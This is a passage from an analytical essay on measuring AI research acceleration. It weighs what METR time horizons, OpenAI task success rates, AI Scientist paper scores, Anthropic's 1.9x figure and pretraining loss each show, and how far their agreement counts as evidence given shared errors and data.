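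A ratio of rates also depends on the scale of the measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Without one, a claim that progress is accelerating may be true on one scale and false on another. Suppose an index rises from 10 to 20 in the first year and to 35 in the second. Progress has sped up in points (10, then 15) but slowed down in percentage growth (100%, then 75%). Similarly, in TasteVal, efficiency accelerated while final scores did not.

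The 1.9 figure still shows faster progress on METR's chosen index, which orders models sensibly. It is weaker evidence that research itself has sped up by the same factor.

### What each claim supports

| Claim | Direction | Rate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's papers score higher with newer models | Yes, on two image datasets, unless the judge merely prefers newer models' writing | No, because the judge's points may not be equal steps | No, because the judge accepts too many papers |
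| OpenAI's unaided success rose from 23% to 46% | Yes, for agents as its researchers use them | Weakly, because the tasks and spending changed | Roughly, for delegated tasks with a clear outcome |
| METR's time horizon keeps doubling | Yes, for well-defined tasks | Roughly, over several years | Weakly, where long tasks are scarce |
| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before | Yes, on clearly defined tasks | Roughly, on one index | No |
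| Claude's lead share rose from under 1% to 26% | Probably | No, unless the rater and weights stayed fixed | No, until people check the ratings |

### When is agreement strong evidence?

All these measures went up, but this is much stronger evidence than a single series only if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. As a rough estimate from Kohli's formula for panels of judges, four measures whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones.

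Agreement between two measures is most convincing when one rules out the main alternative explanation for the other. OpenAI's success rate could have risen because researchers delegated easier tasks, but this can't explain the rise at METR, which tests models on a fixed set of tasks. METR's results could have improved because its tasks leaked into training data or resembled what developers train on, but leaks can't explain the rise at OpenAI, where much of the work is new. Together, the two series are much stronger evidence than either alone that agents have improved at well-defined technical work.

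The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence about open-ended research, because both favour tasks with a checkable result. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and METR relies mainly on automatic scoring. Training by trial and error works best on such tasks, so models could improve quickly on both measures while hardly improving at choosing research questions. Adding a third measure of checkable tasks would make the trend look better established without solving this problem.

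The AI Scientist's scores do cover whole papers, but like the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, they rely at least partly on ratings by language models. If these models overrate fluent, confident work, all three sets of scores could rise together as agents write better. Greater token use could also raise all three, since an agent that uses four times as many tokens may do better on every measure, even if the underlying model is the same.

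Some measures that seem separate also share data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Naam used it to extrapolate METR's time horizons, and OpenAI tracks a version of it in its second *Research acceleration* report, published in November. An ECI trend and a time horizon estimated from it are not fully independent evidence, because both depend on the same benchmarks.

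Pretraining loss would be a useful addition because it needs no set of tasks, and no scaffold, reviewer or rubric can affect it. It measures how well a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training, and lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a curve of pretraining loss for Anthropic's models. OpenAI had released its own curve a month earlier, and loss falls over time in both. Comparing the two companies' values would require measuring loss on the same text and in the same unit.

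Falling loss is therefore evidence that the underlying models are getting better. But it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they do research.
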